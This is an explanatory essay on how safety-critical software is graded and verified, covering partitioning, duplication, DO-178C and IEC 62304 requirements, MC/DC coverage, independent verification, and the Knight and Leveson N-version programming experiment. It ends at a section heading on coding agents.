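Some software gets a high grade only because it shares a computer with more critical software. Suppose one computer runs an autopilot's steering program and a program that shows the pilots information messages. Losing a message would hardly matter, but if the message program could overwrite the steering program's memory, a bug in the message program could make the autopilot steer the aircraft wrongly. The developers would then have to check the message program as thoroughly as the steering program.

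Designers can give the message program a lower level by isolating it so that its mistakes cannot reach the steering program. Isolation does not lower the steering program's level. To do that, designers can duplicate the steering function in independently developed software, so that no single software mistake can cause the worst failure condition.

### Why software takes the grade of what it can disturb

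Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function. The computers shared so little that a fault in one was unlikely to spread, as Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the FAA. But a large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and they all needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. Manufacturers therefore began to run several functions on one shared computer, which saves equipment but gives faults new ways to spread.

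If nothing stops a fault from spreading, less critical software has to take the grade of the most critical software it could disturb. Rushby points out that this can make an aircraft less safe as well as more expensive. When everything in an autopilot has to meet Level A, developers have a reason to leave out useful extras such as continuous self-tests.

The remedy in avionics is partitioning, which isolates software items so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Rushby's benchmark is an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and a dedicated line for every exchange of data. A shared computer should contain faults as well as that system would.

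Developers can't test software on an imaginary system, so Rushby also gives a version suggested by engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker. It requires the software in one partition to behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. A developer can then test a program with the other partitions empty and expect the same results when they are full. This version needs some qualification for partitions that are supposed to exchange data, as most are.

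Partitioning protects a program from errors in other programs on the same processor, but protection from a failure of the processor itself requires spare hardware.

### Memory, time and shared devices

Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to keyboard input that overflowed its buffer and overwrote memory belonging to a critical flight control function.

The usual protection is a memory management unit, hardware that checks every attempt to read or write memory against a table of the memory the current program may use. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, maintains the table. If the message program tries to write to the steering program's memory, the hardware blocks it. Developers can also add the checks to the program itself. Rushby cites a case in which this slowed the program by only 4%. He suggests using this method when adding a minor feature to a critical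 function.

Programs also compete for processor time. A program stuck in a loop could keep the processor indefinitely, so the kernel sets a timer and takes the processor back when the timer expires. For example, a partition might get 20 of every 100 milliseconds, however busy the others are. A fixed timetable like this is easier to verify than a system that chooses the most urgent task while running, but it is less flexible.

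Taking back the processor may not be enough, because the stuck program might hold a lock, an exclusive claim on something other programs need, such as a storage device. The kernel could break the lock, but the device might be halfway through an operation and no longer usable. Rushby therefore recommends that partitions never share such a device directly. A separate partition should own it and handle requests so that one program can't interfere with the service to another.

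A partition can also get all its scheduled time and still run late. For example, if a device is copying data into memory for another partition, the running program waits longer for its own data.

Communication lines need similar protection. According to Rushby, the Clementine spacecraft was lost when a software fault sent unchecked garbage over a shared line and a device read it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. A faulty computer might also transmit constantly and keep the others from sending. Rushby considers the only certain protection to be a separate component that controls the computer's access to the line and does not fail when the computer does.

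Rushby recommends partitioning even between two Level A functions. Their developers have to show that each function does its job and has no unintended effects, and the second is much harder. Sharing a computer creates routes for unintended effects that developers may not have considered when checking each function alone.

### The barrier needs the highest grade

A kernel that protects Level A software from Level D software must itself meet Level A, because a mistake in the kernel could let a fault in the Level D software affect the Level A software. Rushby's rule is that partitioning is at least as critical as the most critical function it supports.

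Isolation therefore saves work only if the software that enforces it is small. Suppose a computer runs 10,000 lines of Level A code and 90,000 lines that would be Level D on their own. Without partitioning, all 100,000 lines need Level A. A partitioning kernel of 10,000 lines would reduce that to 20,000, including the kernel itself. But if the partitions depended on a general-purpose operating system with millions of lines, the developers would have more Level A code than they started with. A small kernel that leaves most operating system services to the partitions avoids this problem.

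Many avionics operating systems follow ARINC 653, an industry standard for the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system. The standard defines what partitioning should do and how applications use it, but following it does not prove that a given product keeps its partitions apart, and Rapita Systems quotes a warning against assuming so. The developer still needs evidence that the partitions stay apart with the actual operating system, processor and settings.

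DO-178C requires developers to show the integrity of the partitioning even at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Holloway and Graydon include this requirement in their reconstruction of the standard's argument for Level D software. The requirement makes sense even for software that can do so little harm, because the partitioning may be the only reason the software is at Level D.

The FAA notes that revision C also applies partitioning to software on different hardware, including multicore processors, and that it removed wording that had left some readers unsure whether revision B allowed partitioning breaches.

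Revision C also added a check on data that crosses the barrier. If a higher-level program takes data from a lower-level one, reviewers should confirm that the higher-level program is protected from bad inputs. For example, a Level A program might reject a wind speed of 900 knots from a Level C program, but it would probably accept 40 knots even if that were wrong. If that error could cause a catastrophe, partitioning would not justify Level C for the program that supplies the figure, because the Level A program is using the data as its designers intended.

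### Segregation in medical device software

IEC 62304 uses the term "segregation" for isolation. When a manufacturer divides a software system into items, each item inherits the system's class unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a different class. In giving that reason, the manufacturer has to explain how the items are segregated.

*IEC 62304*, by LDRA, which sells software testing tools, explains that the 2015 amendment permits separation in software as well as physical separation. It describes dividing a Class C system into a critical item and a less critical one, then dividing the critical item again, so that as little code as possible needs Class C. An infusion pump's maker might separate the dose calculation first from the screen that lists past infusions, and then from the code that formats its result.

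The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to base their case on weak coupling, meaning that the items depend on each other as little as possible. For example, an item that never calls another's functions is more weakly coupled than one that does. The institute considers separate hardware a particularly strong argument.

Weak coupling alone would not meet Rushby's benchmark. Even if the pump's history screen never calls the dose calculation, it could still overwrite the calculation's memory or use the processor for too long. A manufacturer that runs both on one processor should be able to explain what prevents each problem.

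DO-178C requires more proof than IEC 62304. Under DO-178C, partition integrity is an objective at Levels A through D, and the developer must produce verification results for it. IEC 62304 requires a written rationale for the lower class. For Class C software, the manufacturer must also identify any segregation needed to control a risk and state how it will ensure that the segregation works. A careful manufacturer could produce as much evidence as an avionics developer, but how much is enough depends largely on the auditor.

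The saving may also be smaller than it looks. The Johner Institute warns that developers find it hard to follow different rules within one software system, which increases the risk of problems in an audit.

### Duplicating a function

ARP4754 sets out when engineers may assign lower levels to duplicated software.

Safety engineers first identify each functional failure set. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation from an FAA conference, defines this as one member, or a specific group of members, whose misbehaviour leads to a top-level failure condition. A member can be a function or a piece of software. If one member can cause a catastrophic failure condition alone, it needs Level A. If two or more independent members would have to go wrong together, ARP4754A, the 2010 revision, gives the engineers two options:

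- They can put one member at Level A and the others no lower than Level C.
- They can put two members at Level B and any others no lower than Level C.

Under both options, every member must also have at least the level that its own worst effect would require.

Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* says the core principles of ARP4754A remain intact in the current revision. But *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, from the avionics training company Afuzion, lists level assignment among the changes, so a team working to revision B should confirm the options in that revision.

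A single program running on both pilots' attitude displays needs Level A. If two independent teams write a different program for each display, misleading both pilots would take two mistakes. One misleading primary display is still hazardous, so each program needs at least Level B. This rules out the combination of Levels A and C that the first option would otherwise allow, leaving Level A for one program and Level B for the other, or Level B for both.

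One misleading primary display is catastrophic if the standby display is also wrong, so a primary program at Level B needs an independent standby program at Level B or higher. The manufacturer may avoid Level A, but it has to pay for three separate programs.

The main condition for lowering the level through duplication is that the two programs have independent requirements as well as independent code, since both teams would implement any mistake in a shared requirement. If only the code is independent, engineers may lower the level of the two programs, but the shared requirements still need Level A work. Programs written separately from good requirements may also contain similar mistakes.

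The engineers also have to look for shared causes of failure outside the software, such as a faulty sensor that feeds both programs. Afuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* explains that safety engineers carry out a common cause analysis because systems assumed to be independent may not be in practice.

Replacing one Level A program with two Level B programs rests on engineering judgement. Nobody has calculated that the two options are equally safe, because neither level corresponds to a failure rate. The rules for this exchange are also hard to apply by hand on a real aircraft, where one piece of software may belong to many failure sets and must satisfy the rules for all of them. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin turned ARP4754A's rules into a formal theory and built a tool that helps safety specialists check or optimise their choice of levels.

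### The phone app that drained an insulin pump

Isolation and duplication can both fail because of an overlooked shared resource. One example is t:connect, a phone app from Tandem Diabetes Care that displays data from the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump and gives the user limited control of it.

Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones on 12 February 2024. The app could crash and the phone's operating system would restart it, sometimes repeatedly. This caused excessive Bluetooth communication with the insulin pump, which could drain the pump's battery and make it shut down early. Without insulin, a user's blood sugar can rise to a life-threatening level. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 224 injuries and no deaths reported by 15 April, and 85,863 recalled copies of the app. The FDA put the recall in its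 most serious category.

The app and the pump ran on separate processors with separate memory, so the app could not overwrite the pump's software or take its processor time. The design was close to Rushby's ideal in that respect. But the app could make the pump use its radio, which ran on the same battery as the insulin delivery.

An engineer who considered only what the app displayed and what commands it sent could easily have missed this. A crash might have seemed harmless, since the pump can deliver insulin without the app. Automatic restarts, which normally help software recover, made this fault worse.

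The pump also had a low-battery warning as a safeguard, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall after glitches drained insulin*. Users still reported injuries, and the FDA notice advised them to have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep.

Rushby proposes handling a sender that transmits too much by setting a quota on what the receiver will accept. Limiting how often the pump answered the app might have saved much of the battery's charge, although even refusing a connection uses some power.

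The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) records the cause as a software design change. Tandem told users in March to install version 2.7.1, but in August it warned that their batteries might still be draining. It released version 2.8.2 that month, and in October it asked users to delete the app and reinstall that version.

### What isolates a fault in ordinary software

Teams that write ordinary software can also separate components in several ways, each of which stops only some kinds of fault. A process is a running program with its own protected memory. A container is one or more processes with their own view of the machine's files and network. Permissions determine which data and services a program may use. A feature switch lets a team turn part of a program on or off without releasing a new version.

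| Mechanism | Faults it can contain | Faults that can still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Crashes and writes to another program's memory | Heavy use of the processor or disk, and bad data in shared files |
| Container with resource limits | Also excessive use of memory and processor time, and changes to files outside the container | Faults in the operating system kernel that containers share, and damage through a database or network |
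| Permissions | Use of data and services that the program has no right to | Misuse of anything it is allowed to use |
| Feature switch | Further harm after someone turns the feature off | Any harm while the feature is on, and data it has already changed |

Suppose an agent changes the page that shows monthly totals in a payroll system. The page runs in its own container, so a crash would not stop the program that pays people. But if both use the same database account, a mistaken command from the page could delete the pay records despite the container. Turning the page off with a feature switch would not restore them.

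The team could give the page a separate account that can read the records but not change them. The page could still slow the payroll program by reading too much data at once, so the team might have it read from a copy of the database. A mistake on the page could then do little except show wrong totals, which would still matter if a manager used them to approve payments.

None of these mechanisms comes with the evidence that DO-178C requires. Rushby objected to using ordinary processes for partitioning because they depend on a lot of shared operating system code. That dependence may be acceptable for a payroll system, where the operating system is probably much better tested than the team's own code.

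Ordinary software may not need complete isolation. In *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby cites a distinction from aviation regulators between strict and safe protection. A component has strict protection from another if the other cannot affect how it operates, and safe protection if the other cannot affect its safety. By analogy, the payroll team might accept a page that sometimes slows the payroll program by a second, but not one that can change what people are paid.

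Here too, a barrier takes the highest grade of the software it protects. If the page gets a light review because its account cannot change the pay records, any change to that account's permissions needs the same review as the payroll program. Otherwise an agent could remove the protection in a pull request that received only a light review.

Before accepting a lower grade for a component, a reviewer can check these connections between it and more critical software:

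- Databases and files: can the component change, delete or lock anything that the critical software uses?
- Credentials: does it use an account or key with more access than it needs?
- Queues and networks: can it send enough messages to delay or block others?
- Libraries: does the change affect code that the critical software also uses?
- Limited resources: can it use up processor time, memory, disk space, battery power or a paid allowance with an outside service?
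- Settings and releases: can it change the critical software's settings or stop it from starting?
- Restarts: what happens if it crashes and restarts every few seconds all night?
- Results: does any person or program act on its output without checking it?

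## What each level and class requires

The grade determines what the developer has to show. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C, 26 for Level D and none for Level E, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. IEC 62304 instead lists tasks, some for every class and others only for the more serious classes.

Each DO-178C level keeps the objectives of the level below it and adds more.

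| Level | Objectives | Added at this level | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 26 | Correct high-level requirements, and a running program that meets them |
| C | 62 | 36 | Low-level requirements, design and source code; statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 7 | Compatibility with the target computer (3), verifiability (3), decision coverage (1) |
| A | 71 | 2 | Modified condition/decision coverage, and a check of compiled code that has no counterpart in the source |

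Published counts of the objectives differ slightly. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* gives 63 for Level C, but 62 fits the other figures, since Level B has 69 objectives, including seven that Level C doesn't require.

Level C adds about half of the 71 objectives, and Level A adds only two. But the number of objectives a level adds is a poor guide to the work it adds. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which 74% of respondents called the cost of one of the two Level A objectives, the coverage requirement, substantial or nearly prohibitive.

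### Level D: checking the software from outside

High-level requirements describe what the software must do but not how. If an airliner's crew must get a warning when the aircraft flies too fast, a high-level requirement might be that the software turns the warning on within one second of the airspeed passing the limit.

At Level D, the developer shows that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the system's requirements, and that each one traces back to a system requirement. The developer also shows that the executable object code, the compiled program that the aircraft's computer runs, meets the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the actual computer. Any partitioning has to keep the software's parts separate, and any separate files of settings have to be correct and complete.

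Rapita's summary places robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs, at Level C and above, but Holloway and Graydon list robustness against the high-level requirements at Level D. A team working from a summary should therefore check this point in the standard.

Most of the other Level D objectives concern planning, record-keeping, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. Six of them cover configuration management, the control of versions and changes. Holloway and Graydon explain what goes wrong without it. Without clear version labels, nobody can be sure which version a test result belongs to. People may find a fault and then forget it if nobody records it. If the developer does not keep track of its tools, a different compiler version may turn the same source code into a slightly different program.

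These six objectives are the same from Level D to Level A. The level affects only how strictly the developer must control each document.

Software satisfies DO-178C at Level D if its requirements are right and the finished program meets them. The Level D objectives do not require anyone to review the source code, though a sensible developer would probably do so anyway.

### Level C: checking the steps in between

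Level C adds three objectives for the high-level requirements: they must be verifiable, they must follow the developer's own standards for writing requirements, and any algorithms in them must be accurate. Most of the other additions concern the design and source code that come between those requirements and the compiled program.

The developer now has to write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. For the speed warning, one might be "Compare the filtered airspeed with the limit every 50 milliseconds, and turn the warning on after three successive readings above the limit." The developer also has to describe the software's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they exchange data and control.

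This divides one large comparison into several smaller ones. Reviewers check the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, then the source code against the low-level requirements and the architecture. Tests check the compiled program against both levels of requirements. A reviewer can see fairly quickly whether 20 lines of code wait for three successive readings, but would find it much harder to tell whether 2,000 lines will always warn the crew within a second.

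Level C also adds five objectives for checking the tests themselves. For example, reviewers have to confirm that the test procedures are correct and that someone has explained every unexpected result.

### Levels B and A: a few more objectives

Three of the seven objectives that Level B adds concern whether the requirements and design suit the target computer. At lower levels, the developer can leave this to tests of the finished program. At Level B, reviewers should catch mismatches much earlier, such as a design that allows 5 milliseconds for a calculation that takes 8 on the chosen processor.

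Three more require the low-level requirements, architecture and source code to be verifiable. A requirement that the software respond "promptly", for example, isn't testable until it specifies a time. The seventh requires decision coverage.

Level A adds a stricter form of coverage and requires developers to find and verify any code that the compiler adds. When a compiler translates source code into processor instructions, it may insert some that don't correspond to any line of the source, such as a check that the program isn't reading past the end of a list. Tests could exercise every line of the source without triggering these inserted instructions.

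Levels B and A also require more of the checking to be independent of the developer, which the number of objectives does not reflect.

### Measuring what the tests have exercised

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercise. Engineers write tests from the requirements and run them while a tool records which parts of the code the tests reach. They then have to account for any gaps, which may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for.

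Coverage is therefore a check on the tests. Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that if the requirements-based tests already reach enough of the code, the developer needs no more tests. Writing tests from the requirements before measuring coverage matters because an engineer who writes a test by reading an untested line will tend to expect whatever that line does, even if the line is wrong.

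*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why developers rely on such an indirect measure. Nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality, and testing every input is infeasible, but coverage at least shows which code the tests have missed.

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage:

- **Statement coverage (Level C and above):** the tests run every statement at least once.
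- **Decision coverage (Level B and above):** the tests also use every entry and exit point, and every decision comes out both true and false.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC (Level A):** each condition in a decision also comes out both true and false, and the tests show that each one can change the outcome by itself.

A condition is a part of a decision that is simply true or false, with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it.

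### Worked example: A and (B or C)

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting the engines' thrust forwards. Suppose the software may open them only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust (A) and the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground. The code opens the reversers if "A and (B or C)" is true and otherwise does nothing.

The three letters in each test below show whether A, B and C are true or false. In TTF, for example, the pilot has selected reverse thrust and only the left wheels are on the ground.

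One test, TTF, is enough for statement coverage because it makes the decision true and runs the statement that opens the reversers. But the code would also pass this test if it didn't check the pilot's selection.

Decision coverage needs a second test in which the decision is false, such as FTF. This test would catch the forgotten selection, but not the mistake of forgetting the right wheels and writing "A and B", because C is false in both tests.

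MC/DC needs four tests:

| Test | Reverse selected (A) | Left wheels down (B) | Right wheels down (C) | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, which shows that A affects the outcome by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. Code written as "A and B" would now fail the TFT test, because the reversers would stay closed when they should open.

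Testing every combination would take eight tests, so MC/DC halves the number here. The saving grows quickly in longer expressions. Hayhurst and Veerhusen show that a decision joining n conditions with "and" needs n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

MC/DC sometimes requires as many tests as trying every combination of inputs. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give the example of code that should be true when exactly one of two inputs is true, written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Three reasonable tests based on the requirement set both inputs true, then only A, then only B. MC/DC also requires testing the "or" with both inputs false, which brings the total to all four possible combinations.

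### What full coverage can miss

If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", the reversers would open whenever the right wheels were on the ground, even if the pilot had not selected reverse thrust. This could happen during take-off.

The faulty code passes all four tests in the table. It also achieves full MC/DC, because the same pairs of tests show each condition changing the outcome. The mistake appears only when A is false and C is true, and none of the tests has that combination.

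Replacing FTF with FFT would still achieve MC/DC with four tests and would expose the mistake. A tester who thought about the requirement would probably also try leaving reverse thrust unselected with all the wheels on the ground. But the coverage figure is the same for the set of tests that finds this mistake and the set that misses it.

Coverage is also weak evidence that calculations are correct. If a line converts feet to metres with the wrong factor, a test with an altitude of zero would run the line and still get the right answer.

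Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If nobody wrote a requirement for what happens when the two wheel sensors disagree, there may be no code for that case and no gap in the coverage. Under DO-178C, the developer's documents are supposed to be complete, but Holloway and Graydon point out that no objective directly requires the developer to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are. Reviewers may notice an omission when they compare the software's requirements with the system's, but only if the system's requirements include the missing case.

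### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project report, explains that they do not have to justify proof as an alternative method.

A proof can cover every case at once, but someone still has to think of the right property to prove. A developer might try to prove that the reversers never open unless the pilot has selected reverse thrust. With the misplaced brackets, the proof would fail, because the property is false for two of the eight combinations. The method has to be sound, meaning that it can never prove a false property.

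According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, proof can replace tests of the compiled program, except those that show the program works with the target computer. A proof about source code also does not show that the compiler preserved the proved property. One remedy is to write the proved properties into the program as checks, run the integration tests with the checks on and then off, and confirm that the results match. AdaCore sells SPARK, a technology for such proofs, so it has an interest in their wider use.

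In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller tried three methods on the design of a two-channel flight guidance system: theorem proving, in which software helps build and check a proof; model checking, which searches a model's possible states for one that breaks a rule; and abstract interpretation, which works out the range of values a program could produce. The studies show what evidence a developer could offer for the verification objectives, but they are not a complete certification.

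### What IEC 62304 requires of each class

IEC 62304 scales the work mainly by requiring fewer tasks for the less serious classes. SoftwareCPR's *FDA-62304 Summary Comparison Training Aide* (2016) reproduces the standard's summary, as amended in 2015, of which tasks apply to each class. The table follows that summary for the main development work.

| Work | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
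| Software requirements | Yes | Yes, including measures to control risk | As for Class B |
| Architecture | No | Yes, with verification | Also identify any segregation needed to control risk |
| Detailed design | No | Only divide the software into units | Also design each unit and its interfaces, and verify the design |
| Writing the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit verification | No | Yes, against acceptance criteria | Yes, with additional criteria |
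| Integration and integration testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| System testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A unit is a software item that the manufacturer does not divide further. An infusion pump's software might have one unit that calculates the flow rate and another that reads the keypad. Unit verification checks each unit separately, integration testing checks that they work together, and system testing checks the complete software against its requirements.

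For Class A, as for Level D, the manufacturer writes requirements and tests the finished software against them, but has little obligation to examine the steps in between. Planning, release, maintenance, configuration management and problem reporting also apply to every class, though Class A is exempt from some planning and release tasks.

Class B adds most of the checks on the inside of the software. Class C adds less, mainly detailed design, along with more specific criteria for each unit. LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification* lists several of these criteria, such as whether events happen in the right order, how the unit handles faults and memory, and what it does at the limits of its inputs. For the flow-rate unit, a tester might try the lowest and highest permitted weights and then a value just outside each.

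IEC 62304 has no equivalent of DO-178C's three coverage measures. None of its tasks sets a coverage target, although LDRA's briefing suggests that the standard specifies types of structural coverage by class. A manufacturer may choose a target as an acceptance criterion, and an auditor may expect one.

Manufacturers also have some freedom within the tasks. IEC explains that where the standard requires something "as appropriate", the manufacturer must do it unless it can document a justification for not doing so.

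According to SoftwareCPR, the FDA's general guidance on software validation instead calls for essentially every element whatever the risk, but the manufacturer can vary the rigor. Low-risk software would still get a design and unit checks, but they might be brief. Varying the rigor avoids sudden jumps between grades, but it is harder to audit than leaving out whole tasks, because anyone can see whether a task applies, while there is more room for argument over how much rigor is enough.

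### The missing reasons

DO-178C rarely explains why an objective belongs to one level and not another. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's argument, they had to state why each group of objectives was enough to support its conclusion, and they wanted to guess as little as possible. They often found no reason in the standard or the companion document that explains it. For the high-level requirements at Level D, they could write only that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D.

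They then ask why Level C needs three more objectives, and Level B another, if those objectives are enough at Level D. They answer that this depends on details that can be known only for an actual project.

Coverage is one of the few subjects on which the companion document gives reasons, and most of them are thin. Holloway found that it describes statement coverage as "deemed satisfactory" for Level C and decision coverage as "considered sufficient" for the greater hazard at Level B. It gives a fuller explanation for MC/DC. The committee wanted Level A tests to explore the logic fully but recognised that trying every combination was impractical, so it compromised on MC/DC, which engineers had adapted from hardware testing and used on three aircraft programs. This reasoning does not explain why Level B can do without MC/DC.

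The gaps reflect disagreement as well as poor record-keeping. Holloway and Graydon recall that when the committee behind revision C tried to write a full rationale, its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They agreed much less about why, and least of all about which levels the objectives should apply to. Holloway and Graydon suspect this disagreement may be why applicants find that different assessors expect different things.

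In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon separate the main argument, that the software is correct, from a second argument about how much confidence the evidence justifies. Every difference between Levels A and B falls in the second argument. A Level A developer therefore has stronger grounds for believing that its program is correct, although a Level B program may be just as correct.

The division depends partly on judgement. In an earlier count, which he labelled preliminary, Holloway had 21 objectives bearing on correctness at Level A and 20 at Level B, so he must have placed one of the two objectives that Level A adds in the main argument. In the later version he also put the low-level requirements under confidence, after some reflection and advice from DO-178C experts.

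Anyone copying the scheme therefore gets a list of checks without an explanation of how they work together. Holloway warned in 2013 that without knowing why the standard had succeeded, it was hard to predict whether it would continue to do so. Nobody knows which objectives a team can safely leave out, either, if it borrows only part of the standard. The levels reflect what experienced engineers were willing to accept for aircraft. Their judgment deserves some weight, but it does not show that the same check belongs at the same level for a payroll system.

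Coverage targets are especially easy to misapply when copied. A team might demand 100% statement coverage for medium-risk changes because Level C requires it. In DO-178C, that figure applies to tests written from reviewed requirements. If the team has no written requirements and its tests only record what the code does now, full coverage would show little more than that the code runs.

A team that designs its own grades can avoid the problem by writing down which mistake each check is meant to catch and why the check is worth the effort only above a certain grade. For example, the payroll team might require a trial run on last month's data for any change to the pay calculation, because its ordinary tests use round numbers and would miss a rounding mistake. If the team later adds tests with amounts that need rounding, it will know that the main reason for the trial run is gone and can decide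 whether to keep it.

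## Who may do the checking: independent verification by people and by AI

A programmer who misreads a requirement while writing code will probably misread it again while checking the code. DO-178C guards against this by requiring independence for some objectives. Its glossary describes independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. In verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer checks it. A tool may also do the checking if its check is equivalent to a human's.

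The verifier can belong to the same team as the programmer, so two programmers may check each other's code. But where DO-178C requires independence, the person who writes code from a set of low-level requirements should not also write the test cases for those requirements. A coding agent that writes a function and its tests in one session breaks this rule. DO-178C gives little more guidance on independence, and Rapita Systems refers developers to CAST-26, a position paper from an international group of certification authorities.

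Quality assurance, unlike verification, checks that developers follow their own plans and standards. Its independence also includes the authority to ensure that problems are corrected. If developers skip a planned code review to meet a deadline, a verifier may only be able to object, but quality assurance must be able to make them hold the review.

### How independence grows with the level

Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. The lower figures in the table are more common and appear in *What is DO-178C?* by Ansys, which sells tools for developing avionics software. The higher figures come from Rapita Systems.

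| Level | All objectives | Require independence (lower count) | Require independence (higher count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 5 |

The two companies' figures differ by three at every level, and neither company explains its own. Holloway and Graydon note that three objectives cover dealing with the regulator, and that these are the same from Level D to Level A. The higher count may include these three, in which case the difference does not affect who verifies the software.

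By the lower count, the two objectives that require independence at Level D and the five at Level C all concern quality assurance. DO-178C therefore lets developers verify their own work at Level C, even though a failure could injure passengers.

Independent verification begins at Level B. Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives on requirements, algorithms, code and data that now need a second person:

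- High-level requirements: they comply with the system's requirements, they are accurate and consistent, and their algorithms are accurate.
- Low-level requirements and design: the requirements comply with the high-level ones, they are accurate and consistent, and the algorithms are accurate.
- Code: the source code and the compiled program both comply with the low-level requirements.
- Files of settings: they are correct and complete, and their verification is finished.

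Three more objectives require a second person to confirm statement coverage, decision coverage, and coverage of the ways the software's parts exchange data and control. Together, these 13 objectives account for the rise from 5 to 18.

Level B requires independent verification for 13 more objectives than Level C. Of these, only decision coverage is new. The developer already had to meet the other 12 at Level C, but could do so without a second person. Level B is therefore a bigger step than its seven additional objectives suggest. Level A requires independence for another 12 objectives, many of which concern the architecture and the tests.

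### Why the medical standard leaves the choice to the manufacturer

IEC 62304 does not require independent verification for any class of software. Its introduction lets manufacturers decide which part of the organisation performs each task, provided that someone completes it. A programmer could therefore verify their own Class C unit without breaching the standard.

Other rules fill part of this gap. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device makers, bars auditors from auditing their own work. It also requires other specialists to take part in design reviews, but does not explicitly require any of them to be independent. The FDA's old quality rules did require each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, but in February 2026 the FDA replaced most of those rules with ISO 13485. The FDA's nonbinding 2002 guidance on software validation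 still recommends independent evaluation where possible, especially for higher-risk software.

This flexibility probably exists for practical reasons. An avionics supplier can usually find a second qualified engineer, while a device start-up may have only two programmers, both of whom worked on everything. The drawback is that moving from Class A to Class C makes the manufacturer check more, but doesn't make the checker any more likely to notice what the author overlooked.

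### Testing whether separate programmers make separate mistakes

A second person helps only if they do not make the same mistakes as the first. The best-known test of this involved people writing programs rather than reviewing them.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently, so that engineers can multiply their failure rates as they do for pumps. Lowering a software level through duplication relies on the same assumption.

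*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

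The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate, pᵢ, to calculate how often failures would coincide by chance. The probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). If P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

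That gives about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repeat. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once, and rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all affected programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

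### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misstated what the two researchers had done.

The original paper had already addressed several likely objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, but the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, far shorter than a whole real-time system, but Knight and Leveson argued that developers would probably duplicate only the most critical functions.

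Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, which suggests that using students did matter. But programs that fail less often can still fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson limited their result to the problem they had tested, and said that N-version programming might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Showing that two programs almost never fail together would take the same impossible amount of testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

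### The same experiment with coding agents

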